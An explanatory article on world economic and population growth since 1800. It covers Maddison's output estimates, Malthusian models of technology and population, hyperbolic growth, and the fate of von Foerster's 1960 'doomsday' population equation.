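# Economic growth and population since 1800, and whether technological change is accelerating

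## Output, population and technology: the terms of the question

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services produced. For most of history it came mainly from population growth, and the average person lived about as well as their great-grandparents had. From about 1800, first in a few countries and then across the world, output grew persistently faster than population, so income per person kept rising. Economists and historians have argued about the older pattern since Thomas Malthus described it in 1798, and they still disagree about why it ended. They also disagree about whether its end means that the pace of technical advance rose once and then held steady, or that it has been increasing all along, in which case another change as large as the Industrial Revolution may lie ahead.

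### What output measures

Total output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden, in a chapter for the OECD, describe three ways to calculate it. A statistician can add up all incomes (wages, rents, profits and interest), add up all spending on final goods, or add up the value of what each sector produces minus what it buys from other sectors. The subtraction avoids counting flour twice, once at the mill and again in the loaf. Nobody has complete records of any of these for past centuries, so historians combine the records that survive.

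Two adjustments make the totals comparable. The first removes inflation by valuing every year's production at the prices of a single base year, and economists call the result real output. The second converts local currencies at purchasing power parities instead of market exchange rates. A purchasing power parity is the amount of local money that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because housing, local transport and many services cost far less there than in rich countries. Figures adjusted both ways are expressed in "international dollars", which Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* describes as a hypothetical currency with the same purchasing power in every place and year.

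The choice of base year changes the levels of output per person a good deal, but the growth rates much less. Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, put world output per person in 1820 at $667 in 1990 dollars. Bolt and van Zanden put it at $1,174 in 2011 dollars. Most of the gap is due to American prices, which rose by 59 per cent between those two years.

Output per person, also called real GDP per head, is real output divided by population. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' real output.

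### The growth identity

Total output equals the number of people times output per person. If population grows in some year by a fraction n and output per person by a fraction g, total output grows by

(1 + n)(1 + g) − 1 = n + g + ng.

The last term is negligible at rates of one or two per cent (1.0 per cent of 1.3 per cent is 0.013 per cent), so growth of total output equals growth of population plus growth of output per person. Everything else here depends on this identity. For 2026, the United Nations, in *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026), projects that world output will grow by 2.5 per cent, and Statistics Times, in *World population*, expects population to grow by 0.83 per cent. Output per person should therefore rise by about 1.7 per cent.

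The identity is true by definition, so it holds whether extra people make everyone richer by having more ideas or poorer by crowding the land.

### The world before and after 1820

*The Maddison Project* (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2024) reported that world output per person rose by 1,271 per cent between 1820 and 2020, to 13.7 times its original level. Maddison's figure for world population in 1820 is 1,041.8 million, and the reference article *World population* gives 7.8 billion for March 2020. The latter is consistent with *World Population Day* (US Census Bureau, 2026), which dates the eight-billion mark to 2023. Population therefore grew by a factor of 7.5, and total output by a factor of 13.7 × 7.5, or roughly a hundred.

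Maddison estimated that population in the year 1 was 230.8 million and output per person was $445, which allows the same calculations for the eighteen centuries that followed.

| | Multiple, 1 to 1820 | Growth per year | Multiple, 1820 to 2020 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4.5 | 0.083% | 7.5 | 1.0% |
| Output per person | 1.5 | 0.022% | 13.7 | 1.3% |
| Total output | 6.8 | 0.105% | about 100 | 2.3% |

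The older figures are much less reliable. Maddison wrote that for the centuries before 1820 the documentation is weaker and the "element of conjecture bigger". The modern rate is more reliable. Bolt and van Zanden's series, which ends in 2016, shows a 12.5-fold rise in output per person, which also works out at 1.3 per cent a year.

Before 1820, population growth accounted for nearly four-fifths of output growth, a pattern Maddison called "largely extensive". Since 1820 it has accounted for a little over two-fifths. Its share fell even though population growth became about twelve times faster, because growth in output per person became about sixty times faster.

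The growth rate must have risen at some point, whether or not the estimates for the year 1 are right. Maddison took about $400 a year as bare subsistence. If the world average had grown at 1.3 per cent a year to reach his figure of $667 in 1820, it would have been $400 in about 1780. People cannot live for long below subsistence, so the modern average rate cannot have held for the world as a whole much earlier than that. If the 1820 figure were twice as high, the date would move back by only 53 years.

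### Two meanings of "outpace"

The claim that economic growth outpaced population growth may mean only that total output grew faster than population. By the identity, this happens whenever output per person rises, however slowly. Or the claim may mean that output per person itself grew faster than population, which requires total output to grow more than twice as fast as population. Maddison's average annual rates for the world show how much these claims differ.

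| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.54% | 0.93% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 1.30% | 2.11% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.88% | 1.82% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.93% | 2.92% | 4.90% |
| 1973–2001 | 1.62% | 1.41% | 3.05% |

On these estimates, total output has grown faster than population in every period since the year 1000, and the margin widened after 1820. Output per person first grew faster than population after 1820, but population grew faster in 1913–1950 and 1973–2001.

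Neither comparison measures progress well. By Maddison's figures, Latin America's population fell from 17.5 million to 8.6 million between 1500 and 1600, and its total output fell by almost half. Output per person rose slightly, from $416 to $438, because output fell less sharply than population, so output "outpaced" population even though both collapsed. The stricter comparison can also mislead. In 2026 output per person is growing about twice as fast as population, a higher ratio than in the boom of 1950–1973, but it is growing much more slowly than it did then. The ratio rose because population growth fell by more.

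### Productivity, the usual stand-in for technology

Output per person can rise with no new technology, as it did for the Latin American survivors. It can also rise because people work longer. The historian Jan de Vries called such an increase in work in early modern Europe the "industrious revolution". Technology can also improve without raising output per person if population grows to absorb the extra output, as Malthus described. China may be an example. In Maddison's estimates, its population rose from 103 million in 1500 to 381 million in 1820, and its total output also grew 3.7-fold, so output per person was $600 on both dates. (Later estimates show output per person falling by about a third during the eighteenth century.) New crops and methods may have fed the extra people, or more land and harder work may have done so, and we cannot tell which from output per person alone.

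Economists try to separate them by counting inputs. They inherited from Adam Smith and David Ricardo a list of three factors of production: land, labour and capital, the last meaning tools, buildings and machines. Each input gets a weight equal to the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by one per cent. Productivity growth is then whatever the inputs leave unexplained:

productivity growth = output growth − (weight of land × growth of land + weight of labour × growth of labour + weight of capital × growth of capital).

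A hypothetical economy has weights of 0.1 for land, 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for capital. In one year, its land stays fixed, its labour grows by 1 per cent, and its capital and output each grow by 3 per cent. The inputs account for 0 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 percentage points of the output growth, and productivity growth accounts for the other 1.5.

The usual stand-in for technology is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured inputs such as land, capital and hours worked do not explain. It differs from output per hour worked, which also rises when workers simply get more machines. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of anything left uncounted, such as better schooling (unless the economist lists skills as a separate input), a good harvest, more honest courts and errors in the data. Calculating it requires estimates of the inputs as well as output. Estimates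 of the inputs barely exist for the whole world over many centuries, so arguments about very long-run technological change mostly rely on output per person, total output or, for the remotest periods, population.

### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time is then constant, and is roughly 70 divided by that percentage. Output per person doubles in about 53 years at 1.3 per cent a year, and total output doubles in about 30 years at 2.3 per cent. At the pre-1820 rate, output per person would have taken some 3,100 years to double.

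Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) plotted gross world product since 10,000 BCE on a scale that gives every tenfold increase the same height. Exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart, but even the best-fitting line matched the data poorly, because the world economy had tended to double faster as it grew larger.

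Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level. With Y for the level and s for a constant,

growth rate = s × Y^B.

The scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time size doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next three take 20, 10 and 5, and the infinite series of doublings takes 80 years in total. At that date the formula reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. Any B above zero produces a singularity, but the date depends on B. With B at 0.5 and the same first doubling of 40 years, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 137 years.

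Some superexponential growth accelerates for ever but remains finite at every date. The middle column below shows an example, a quantity that grows twice as fast during its second doubling as during its first, three times as fast during its third, and so on.

| | Exponential | Superexponential, no singularity | Hyperbolic, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years |
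| 2nd doubling | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 3rd doubling | 40 years | 13.3 years | 10 years |
| 4th doubling | 40 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 5th doubling | 40 years | 8 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 400 years | 117 years | 79.9 years |
| Time to infinity | never | never | 80 years |

The two accelerating columns are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings, and most historical series contain only a few rough doublings. No real economy or population can become infinite, so if a fitted curve has a singularity, the formula must stop applying by that date. Human population no longer follows such a curve. According to Equitable Growth, the economist Michael Kremer calculated that until 1950 the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, which is the case B = 1. The rate peaked in 1963, at over 2 per cent a year, and has since more than halved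 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*).

### A higher rate and a rising rate

Population figures also show how easily people confuse a total, its yearly increase and its growth rate. The growth rate peaked in 1963. The number of people added each year kept rising until 1990, when it reached about 93.7 million, according to Statistics Times. The total is still rising, and the Census Bureau projects that it will peak in 2092. Someone looking at the yearly additions in 1985 would have seen them rising and might have concluded that population growth was speeding up, although the growth rate had peaked two decades earlier.

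Larger absolute gains in income can also be mistaken for faster growth. Growth of 1.3 per cent added about $15 to the average output per person of 1820 and would add about $190 to that of 2016, in 2011 dollars. Each generation sees larger absolute gains than its parents did, although the growth rate has not changed. In the sense that matters for forecasts, accelerating technological change means that the percentage growth rate of productivity is rising.

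So the jump from 0.022 to 1.3 per cent a year does not show that growth is accelerating now. The growth rate of output per person could have made a step change, a one-time move from one roughly steady rate to a higher one, with exponential growth since then. It could also have been rising the whole time. Both histories could produce the same two averages, so telling them apart requires growth rates from several periods after the break.

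Even then, the answer can depend on how one divides the data into periods and weights the countries. In Bolt and van Zanden's series, world output per person almost doubled between 1820 and 1900, doubled again in the 60 years to 1960, and then again in slightly less than 40, which looks like steady acceleration. Measured by decade, however, growth of the world average peaked at 3.1 per cent a year in the 1960s, fell to 1.3 per cent in the 1980s and recovered to 2.9 per cent in 2000–2010. If each country's growth is weighted by its population, the 2000s were the fastest decade, at 4.2 per cent, because the poor countries where most people live were catching up with the rich ones.

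## Malthus's model and what it says about technology before 1800

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, gave the best-known explanation of why extra output before 1800 went mostly into extra people. In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that people can multiply much faster than they can increase their food supply. The population of the United States, where land was plentiful, was doubling every 25 years. No long-settled country could double its harvests that often, so something had to limit its population. Malthus described preventive checks, such as late marriage, which lower the birth rate, and positive checks, such as disease, war and extreme poverty, which raise the death rate. Both grow stronger as people get poorer and weaker as they get richer. A new crop or a better plough therefore makes people richer for a while, until the population grows enough to use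 up the extra food.

The same reasoning yields a theory of wages. David Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) defined the natural price of labour as the wage at which workers can raise just enough children to keep their number constant. When the market wage is higher than that, workers have larger families, labour becomes plentiful and the wage falls back. When it is lower, hardship reduces their number until the wage recovers. A growing population also pushes up the price of food, because each additional bushel takes more labour to grow.

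Later writers called this the iron law of wages, meaning that wages always return to subsistence. Ricardo was less rigid, because his natural wage had to cover the comforts that habit had made essential and so could be well above what a person needs to survive. He also thought that in an "improving society", where capital keeps growing, the market wage could stay above the natural wage "for an indefinite period".

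### One invention and one plague

Economists now write the argument as two relationships. The first is a formula for production:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α).

Y is total output, A is productivity, Z is land and L is labour. The exponent α is the weight of land in production, also called the land share. If the number of workers is proportional to population, output per person (y) is, apart from a constant,

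y = A × (Z/L)^α.

Land is fixed, so a larger population must farm smaller plots or worse soil. One per cent more people therefore means about α per cent less income per person. Economists call this diminishing returns to labour.

The second relationship connects income to births and deaths. At some level of income, called here the break-even income, births equal deaths and population is constant. Population grows when income is above that level and shrinks when income is below it.

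Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used the Black Death, the plague that struck in 1348, to estimate α for England. They compared the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the change in population and, after allowing for capital, put α at 0.54. They estimate that it had fallen to 0.29 by 1860, mainly because of coal. A coal-burning steam engine needed very little land, while earlier sources of energy needed a great deal to grow fodder for draught animals, food for labourers and wood for fires. England is only one country, but 0.5 is a reasonable round number for a farming economy.

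Suppose that α is 0.5 and a new plough raises productivity by 10 per cent. Income per person immediately rises by 10 per cent, which puts it above break-even, so births outnumber deaths. As population grows, plots shrink and income per person gradually falls. Population stops growing once it is 21 per cent larger, because 1.1 divided by the square root of 1.21 is 1. Total output is then also 21 per cent higher, but income per person is back where it started, so comparing incomes from before and long after the plough's introduction would not reveal the rise in productivity.

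Bouscasse and colleagues estimated that the Black Death cut England's population by 32 per cent. With α at 0.5, a loss of that size reduces total output by only about 18 per cent, because the survivors still have all the land, so income per person rises by about a fifth. The survivors then have larger families. Over the following generations, population rises and income per person falls until both return to their old levels, with no change in productivity at any point.

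England's history followed much the same pattern, but with a long series of plagues instead of one. Between 1300 and 1450 its population halved and real wages rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Steinsson concludes that productivity barely grew over that period, because otherwise the same number of people would have earned more.

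### Converting population growth into technology growth

In growth rates, and with land fixed, the formula for income becomes

growth of output per person = productivity growth − α × population growth.

If productivity rises steadily and population keeps absorbing the gains, output per person is constant and the left-hand side is zero. Population then grows at the rate of productivity growth divided by α. Turned round, this gives a way to estimate the pace of technical advance in centuries that left no records of it:

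productivity growth = α × population growth.

When income per person is rising as well, its growth has to be added back:

productivity growth = growth of output per person + α × population growth.

World population grew by roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1820. With α at 0.5, productivity growth was therefore about 0.05 per cent a year. Bouscasse and colleagues did a similar calculation with Michael Kremer's figures for world population, which show growth of 0.6 per cent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Using the slope of 0.70 that they had found before allowing for capital, they obtained productivity growth of 0.4 per cent a decade.

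Between 1820 and 2020 output per person grew by 1.3 per cent a year and population by 1.0 per cent. Productivity growth would have been 1.8 per cent a year if α had stayed at 0.5. It is 1.6 per cent with England's value of α for 1860, and 1.4 per cent with an α of 0.1, a plausible figure for an economy in which few people farm. All three rates are roughly thirty times the earlier rate.

The thirtyfold jump is smaller than the sixtyfold jump in the growth of output per person because income per person leaves out most of the progress made before 1820. It is slightly smaller still if we accept Maddison's estimate that income was already rising by 0.022 per cent a year. Adding that to half of his population growth rate gives 0.06 per cent a year for the earlier period, and a jump of between 22 and 28 times.

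The same calculation, applied to shorter periods of Maddison's data with α at 0.5 throughout, gives these annual rates.

| Period | Growth of output per person | α × population growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.00% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.05% | 0.135% | 0.19% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.54% | 0.20% | 0.74% |

Output per person grew at the same slow rate in 1000–1500 and 1500–1820. Productivity growth nearly doubled between the two periods, but all of the increase went into faster population growth. If the estimates are even roughly right, technological progress was accelerating before 1800 without making the average person much better off.

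Land was not really fixed after 1500, because European settlers began farming large areas of the Americas and farmers everywhere cleared forests and drained marshes. Counting this as more land means subtracting the growth rate of land, multiplied by α, from productivity growth. If the world's farmland had grown by 0.1 per cent a year (a made-up figure) between 1500 and 1820, productivity growth in that period would drop from 0.19 to 0.14 per cent a year.

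Accounting for capital affects the estimate of productivity growth after 1820 more than the estimate for earlier centuries. While income per person is constant, tools and buildings per person are likely to be roughly constant too, so productivity growth is still α times population growth. After 1820, some of the rise in income came from giving each worker more machines. If capital grew in step with output and had a weight of 0.35, the English estimate for 1860, and α is 0.29, the estimate of productivity growth since 1820 falls from 1.6 to about 1.1 per cent a year. That is still some twenty times the rate before 1820.

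An engine that makes production less dependent on land is a technical advance, but an economist can record it either as higher productivity or as a fall in α. For England between 1800 and 1870, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated productivity growth of 16 per cent a decade with α constant and 5 per cent with α falling.

### Whether fertility alone changed

Smaller families alone cannot explain the rise in income between 1820 and 2020. People had once turned every productivity gain into more children, and when they stopped, the gains could raise incomes instead. But if productivity had kept growing at its old rate of 0.05 per cent a year and population had stayed constant, the formula implies that income would also have grown at 0.05 per cent a year, or by about a tenth over two centuries. It actually increased 13.7-fold.

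The actual gap is even wider because population grew 7.5-fold over those two centuries. With fixed land and α at 0.5, that growth would have cut income per person by almost two-thirds if productivity had not risen. If technology had kept growing at the old rate, income per person could have risen by 1.3 per cent a year only if population had fallen by 2.5 per cent a year, halving every 28 years.

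Fertility still affected how far incomes rose. With productivity growing at 1.8 per cent a year and α at 0.5, population would have to grow by 3.6 per cent a year to offset all the gains. The American population that impressed Malthus, doubling every 25 years, was growing by 2.8 per cent a year. Even if the whole world's population had grown that fast, income per person would have risen by 0.4 per cent a year. Population actually grew more slowly, so income per person rose by 1.3 per cent a year.

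This arithmetic rules out a change in fertility with no change in the pace of technology. Smaller families may still have helped to speed up technological change. In some later models, for instance, they do so because parents can afford more schooling for each child.

### Denser or richer by 1500

If Malthus was right, technologically advanced pre-industrial countries should have been more densely populated than others but hardly any richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that did not depend on population density, because denser populations may also invent more.

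They used the number of years since most people within each country's present borders took up farming. The idea comes from Jared Diamond, who argued that societies which farmed early could support people who did not grow food, and that these people developed writing, science and cities. The measure seems to track technology, since countries that had farmed for longer had more advanced communications and transport in the year 1000.

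Some unknown factor might still have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To guard against this, Ashraf and Galor also predicted when farming began in each region from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species native to it in prehistory. By 1500 useful crops and livestock had spread far from their origins, so a region's native species should have affected its population density then only by bringing farming there sooner.

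Across 147 countries, those that had farmed for one per cent longer had, on average, 1.09 per cent more people per square kilometre in 1500, after adjusting for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. In the 96 countries with data on native species, the estimate based on those species was 2.08 per cent.

Estimates of income in 1500 exist for only 31 of the countries. Ashraf and Galor ran the same comparison for both outcomes in those countries.

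| | Effect on population density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more years since farming began | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| 1% more productive land | +0.58% | +0.04% |

Neither income effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the pattern is similar for the years 1 and 1000. It also holds when a direct index of technology replaces the years of farming. In the year 1000, a 1 per cent higher score on that index was associated with 4.3 per cent higher population density across 140 countries, but only 0.06 per cent higher income across the 26 with income data.

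The test's evidence on income is much weaker than its evidence on population density. Ashraf and Galor had income data for too few countries to use the native species, and the margin of error around the 0.16 per cent estimate runs from slightly below zero to about 0.4 per cent. An effect on income as large as the effect on density is very unlikely, but a modest one is entirely possible, so the more advanced societies of 1500 may have been somewhat richer than the others.

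The test may also be circular, because the incomes are Maddison's. If he filled gaps by assuming that everybody before 1500 lived near subsistence, his figures would automatically confirm Malthus. Maddison denied doing this. Ashraf and Galor tried giving less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure, which might be a sign of guesswork, and the effect for 1500 was 0.17 per cent. For a harder test, they gave more weight to populous countries. If Maddison had overstated incomes in the advanced countries, this would magnify the error and count against Malthus. The effect rose to 0.28 per cent. Neither estimate for 1500 is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the reweighted effects for the year 1000, 0.12 and 0.14 per cent, do pass a lenient test of significance. Neither weighting can make up for the missing evidence about what people earned.

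### How fast population responded

Economists have tried to measure how long Malthusian adjustment took in England. They usually estimate its half-life, the number of years a population needs to regain half the people it lost in a plague. Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson estimated 107 years in 2002, and Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills estimated 431 in 2009, both using data that start in 1540. Bouscasse and colleagues, whose data start in 1250, estimated 356 years if people always worked the same number of days a year, and 115 if working days fell after the Black Death and later rose, as some historians believe.

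These half-lives differ by a factor of four, which is not surprising when the English record contains only one great collapse and one great recovery. Even with the shortest, 107 years, England would have taken until 1455 to make up half of its losses if nothing else had happened after 1348. With the longest, 431 years, it would have taken until 1779.

The adjustment was slow because births and deaths barely responded to income. Real daily wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, and in the version with constant working days this added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth. The margin of error for that response includes zero. In the version with changing working days, the response is clearly above zero, but a doubling of income still adds only about 6 percentage points a decade to population growth.

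A response this weak is hard to reconcile with the claim that income was stuck at subsistence. A rise in income could last several generations before population growth reversed it. Steady technical progress also keeps income permanently above the break-even level, because population must grow to offset the gains and it grows only when income is above that level. When the response is weak, income must be well above it.

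At the old world rate of productivity growth, 0.05 per cent a year, population must grow by 1 per cent a decade if α is 0.5. That growth requires an income about 12 per cent above break-even with the stronger of the two English responses, and about 40 per cent above with the weaker one. Bouscasse and colleagues calculated that faster productivity growth, of 3 per cent a decade, would eventually double real wages in pre-industrial England, and that 6 per cent would quadruple them. The break-even income need not be a starvation income, since it depends on hygiene, marriage customs and how violent the society is.

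Ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic all seem to have had long periods of prosperity, and critics such as the economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson have cited such episodes against Malthus. A weak population response to wages helps reconcile these episodes with his model. With a weak response, a few centuries of modest technical progress can raise wages several-fold, and wages take centuries to sink back after the progress stops. But a theory that allows several centuries of high wages is no longer an iron law, and the incomes of any one century can do little to refute it.

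Slow population responses weaken the claim about subsistence more than the estimates of technology growth. Adding the growth of output per person to α times population growth requires no assumption about births or deaths, so it works however slowly they responded to income. The shortcut that uses population alone does need income per person to be roughly constant, but that is a fair approximation over thousands of years. By 1500 the average country in Ashraf and Galor's main sample had been farming for some 4,400 years, about ten times even the longest half-life.

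As land became less important, each extra person reduced everyone else's income by less, so incomes returned to break-even even more slowly. By 1860 England's half-life had lengthened to 240 years assuming the number of working days changed, or 560 years assuming it stayed constant. Bouscasse and colleagues calculated that, with the land share of 1860, productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade would eventually have raised real wages eighteenfold, even if births and deaths had kept responding to income as before.

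## The 1960 population equation that pointed to November 2026

In Malthus's model, population growth slows as people crowd the land. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that humanity as a whole instead grows faster as it becomes more numerous. Their equation, published in *Science*, matched the population estimates they had for the previous two thousand years. If the pattern continued, the population would become infinite on or about 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

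### Why a larger population might grow faster

Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food and level off. Biologists describe this with a growth rate that falls as numbers rise. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that description for creatures that cannot communicate, but argued that people can communicate and so form coalitions. As the coalitions merge, humanity comes to resemble a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may play better by protecting its members from more hazards and improving their living conditions, so that births exceed deaths by a wider margin. The growth of cities and mass communication seemed to them to fit this picture.

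This is hyperbolic growth. For a population of N and a scale exponent of B, the number of people added per year is

dN/dt = s × N^(1+B).

For any B above zero the solution is

N = 1 / [B × s × (t₀ − t)]^(1/B),

where s is a constant, t is the date and t₀ is the date of the singularity. When B is 1, the growth rate is simply 1 divided by the number of years left. Population grows by 1 per cent a year a hundred years before t₀ and by 2 per cent fifty years before it.

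The equation has no separate term for technology or income, which Michael Kremer's later model supplied.

### The fit, the date and the joke

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from May 2021 to May 2032.

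The choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. The figure 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, but the fit is too loose to identify even the year. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen making both points.

The three also overstated how safe the extrapolation was. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. But that 4 per cent is measured in years since the birth of Christ, and over that period their equation takes the population from about three billion to infinity.

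It is less clear how seriously they meant the warning. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article with a straight face and never wrote about human population again. Yet the article ends with a practical proposal, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population constant by cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the article with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the aim was to persuade people to limit their numbers before the planet's finite resources limited them.

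### Ahead of schedule until about 1993

In 1960, TIME reported the prediction as the latest warning of human extinction, this one backed by "earnest and scholarly equations". The demographer Ansley Coale was among those who wrote to *Science* about it, in what Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* calls a "rich and, at times, petty debate". Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter and then, as MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers, had to rewrite it in a hurry when *Science* told him the letter was a spoof.

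The exchange lasted for decades. Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two batches of letters from 1961 and a 1962 article by the three who wrote the 1960 one, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what happens if a pattern continues, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 article's title is a forecast, but its subtitle is a projection because it adds "if it grows as it has grown". James Serrin asked in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby reported that world population was "still ahead of schedule".

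The middle column below shows the population the formula gives for the middle of each year, and the right-hand column shows rounded estimates of the actual population.

| | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

World population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year, but the total population stayed above the formula's prediction until about 1993. The formula implied growth of only 1.55 per cent in 1963, so the gap was still widening. By 1977 the formula's rate had reached 2 per cent and the actual rate had fallen below that, so from then on the gap shrank. Growth is now about 0.83 per cent a year.

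The fall in birth rates determined when the curve failed and how gently, but it would have failed soon afterwards even if nobody had chosen to have a smaller family. By 1991 it required the whole world's population to grow by 2.8 per cent a year, the rate Malthus gave for the fast-growing American population. By 2017 it required 10 per cent, which would take one birth a year for every ten people of any age or sex, even if nobody died. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by the end of 2025 the population would have been doubling every six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

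*Science* marked the anniversary with a reflection by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). According to Rocha, Birchenall revived the article's modelling idea and reviewed its successes and its final failure, but missed that von Foerster was writing tongue-in-cheek. The day before the predicted date, BBC Radio 4 discussed the prediction with a mathematician, who explained in Hart (2026), *News just in*, the underlying idea that people, unlike bacteria, can think of ways to overcome a shortage. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did not allow for this, but the article called for it. Average fertility has since fallen to about the level the article recommended, without any worldwide control mechanism.

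### A break near 1700

The formula fits ancient population less well than modern population. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but Maddison estimated 231 million. A larger ancient population implies less growth in the centuries that followed, so the early part of the curve should be flatter than a single hyperbola allows.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found such a shape in data running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, at about 0.04 per cent a year. For the next 4,700 years the growth rate rose slowly, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700 population began to follow a much steeper hyperbola, which would reach infinity in 2030, but in recent decades it has fallen below that curve.

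The two curves cross in 1693, where the earlier one implies growth of 0.09 per cent a year and the later one 0.39 per cent, about four times as much. If this is right, von Foerster's single smooth acceleration was two separate accelerations with a jump in the growth rate between them. The exact year deserves little weight, because it is only the point where two fitted curves cross, and the older data are reconstructions. Whether world output contains similar jumps is a separate dispute.

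Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. The date seems too early for that explanation. Hardly anyone had a steam engine in 1700, and China's population more than tripled between 1500 and 1820 without them. Also, two quantities that both rise steeply for three centuries will match well whether or not either one drives the other.

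World population departed from the hyperbola before 2000, although Yakovenko dates the departure to after that year. The fitted hyperbola, before any correction for the slowdown, gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, over a third more than there were. The growth rate had by then been falling for decades.

### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

Because population cannot be infinite, Yakovenko replaced the last part of the hyperbola with a curve that peaks in 2030, when the hyperbola would become infinite. Population would reach 8.23 billion that year and then fall as steeply as it had risen, to 5.8 billion by 2062. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the peak would come in the mid-2080s.

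The world has probably passed the predicted maximum already. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives the current population as around 8.3 billion. Yakovenko used a World Bank series that runs slightly below the UN's, but even that series was at 8.06 billion in 2023 and would have reached 8.23 billion by early 2026 at current growth.

The predicted fall is even harder to believe. Losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years would require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year, but only a little over 60 million people now die each year. The predicted collapse results from choosing a formula whose two sides are mirror images, not from anything in the data. Another physicist, Sergei Kapitza, had proposed a curve that levels off instead. Yakovenko rejected it because the yearly increase in population peaked long before 2030.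 That is a fair objection to Kapitza's curve, but it is not evidence for the symmetrical one.

The world's population could still peak earlier than the UN projects. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis which concludes that people are probably already having too few children to replace themselves, for the first time on record. Population usually keeps growing for decades after that happens, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. A peak in 2030 is therefore very unlikely, but the UN's projection of a peak in the 2080s could still be revised.

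### Whether the loop broke in 1960

In the essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander used the failure of the population curve to explain a slowdown in the economy. His argument starts from a loop in which people invent things, inventions raise output, extra output supports more people, and more people invent more. The Malthusian formula shows why this loop would produce a hyperbola. If the growth rate of productivity is proportional to the number of people, and population absorbs every gain, then the growth rate of population is also proportional to the number of people, which is the case B = 1.

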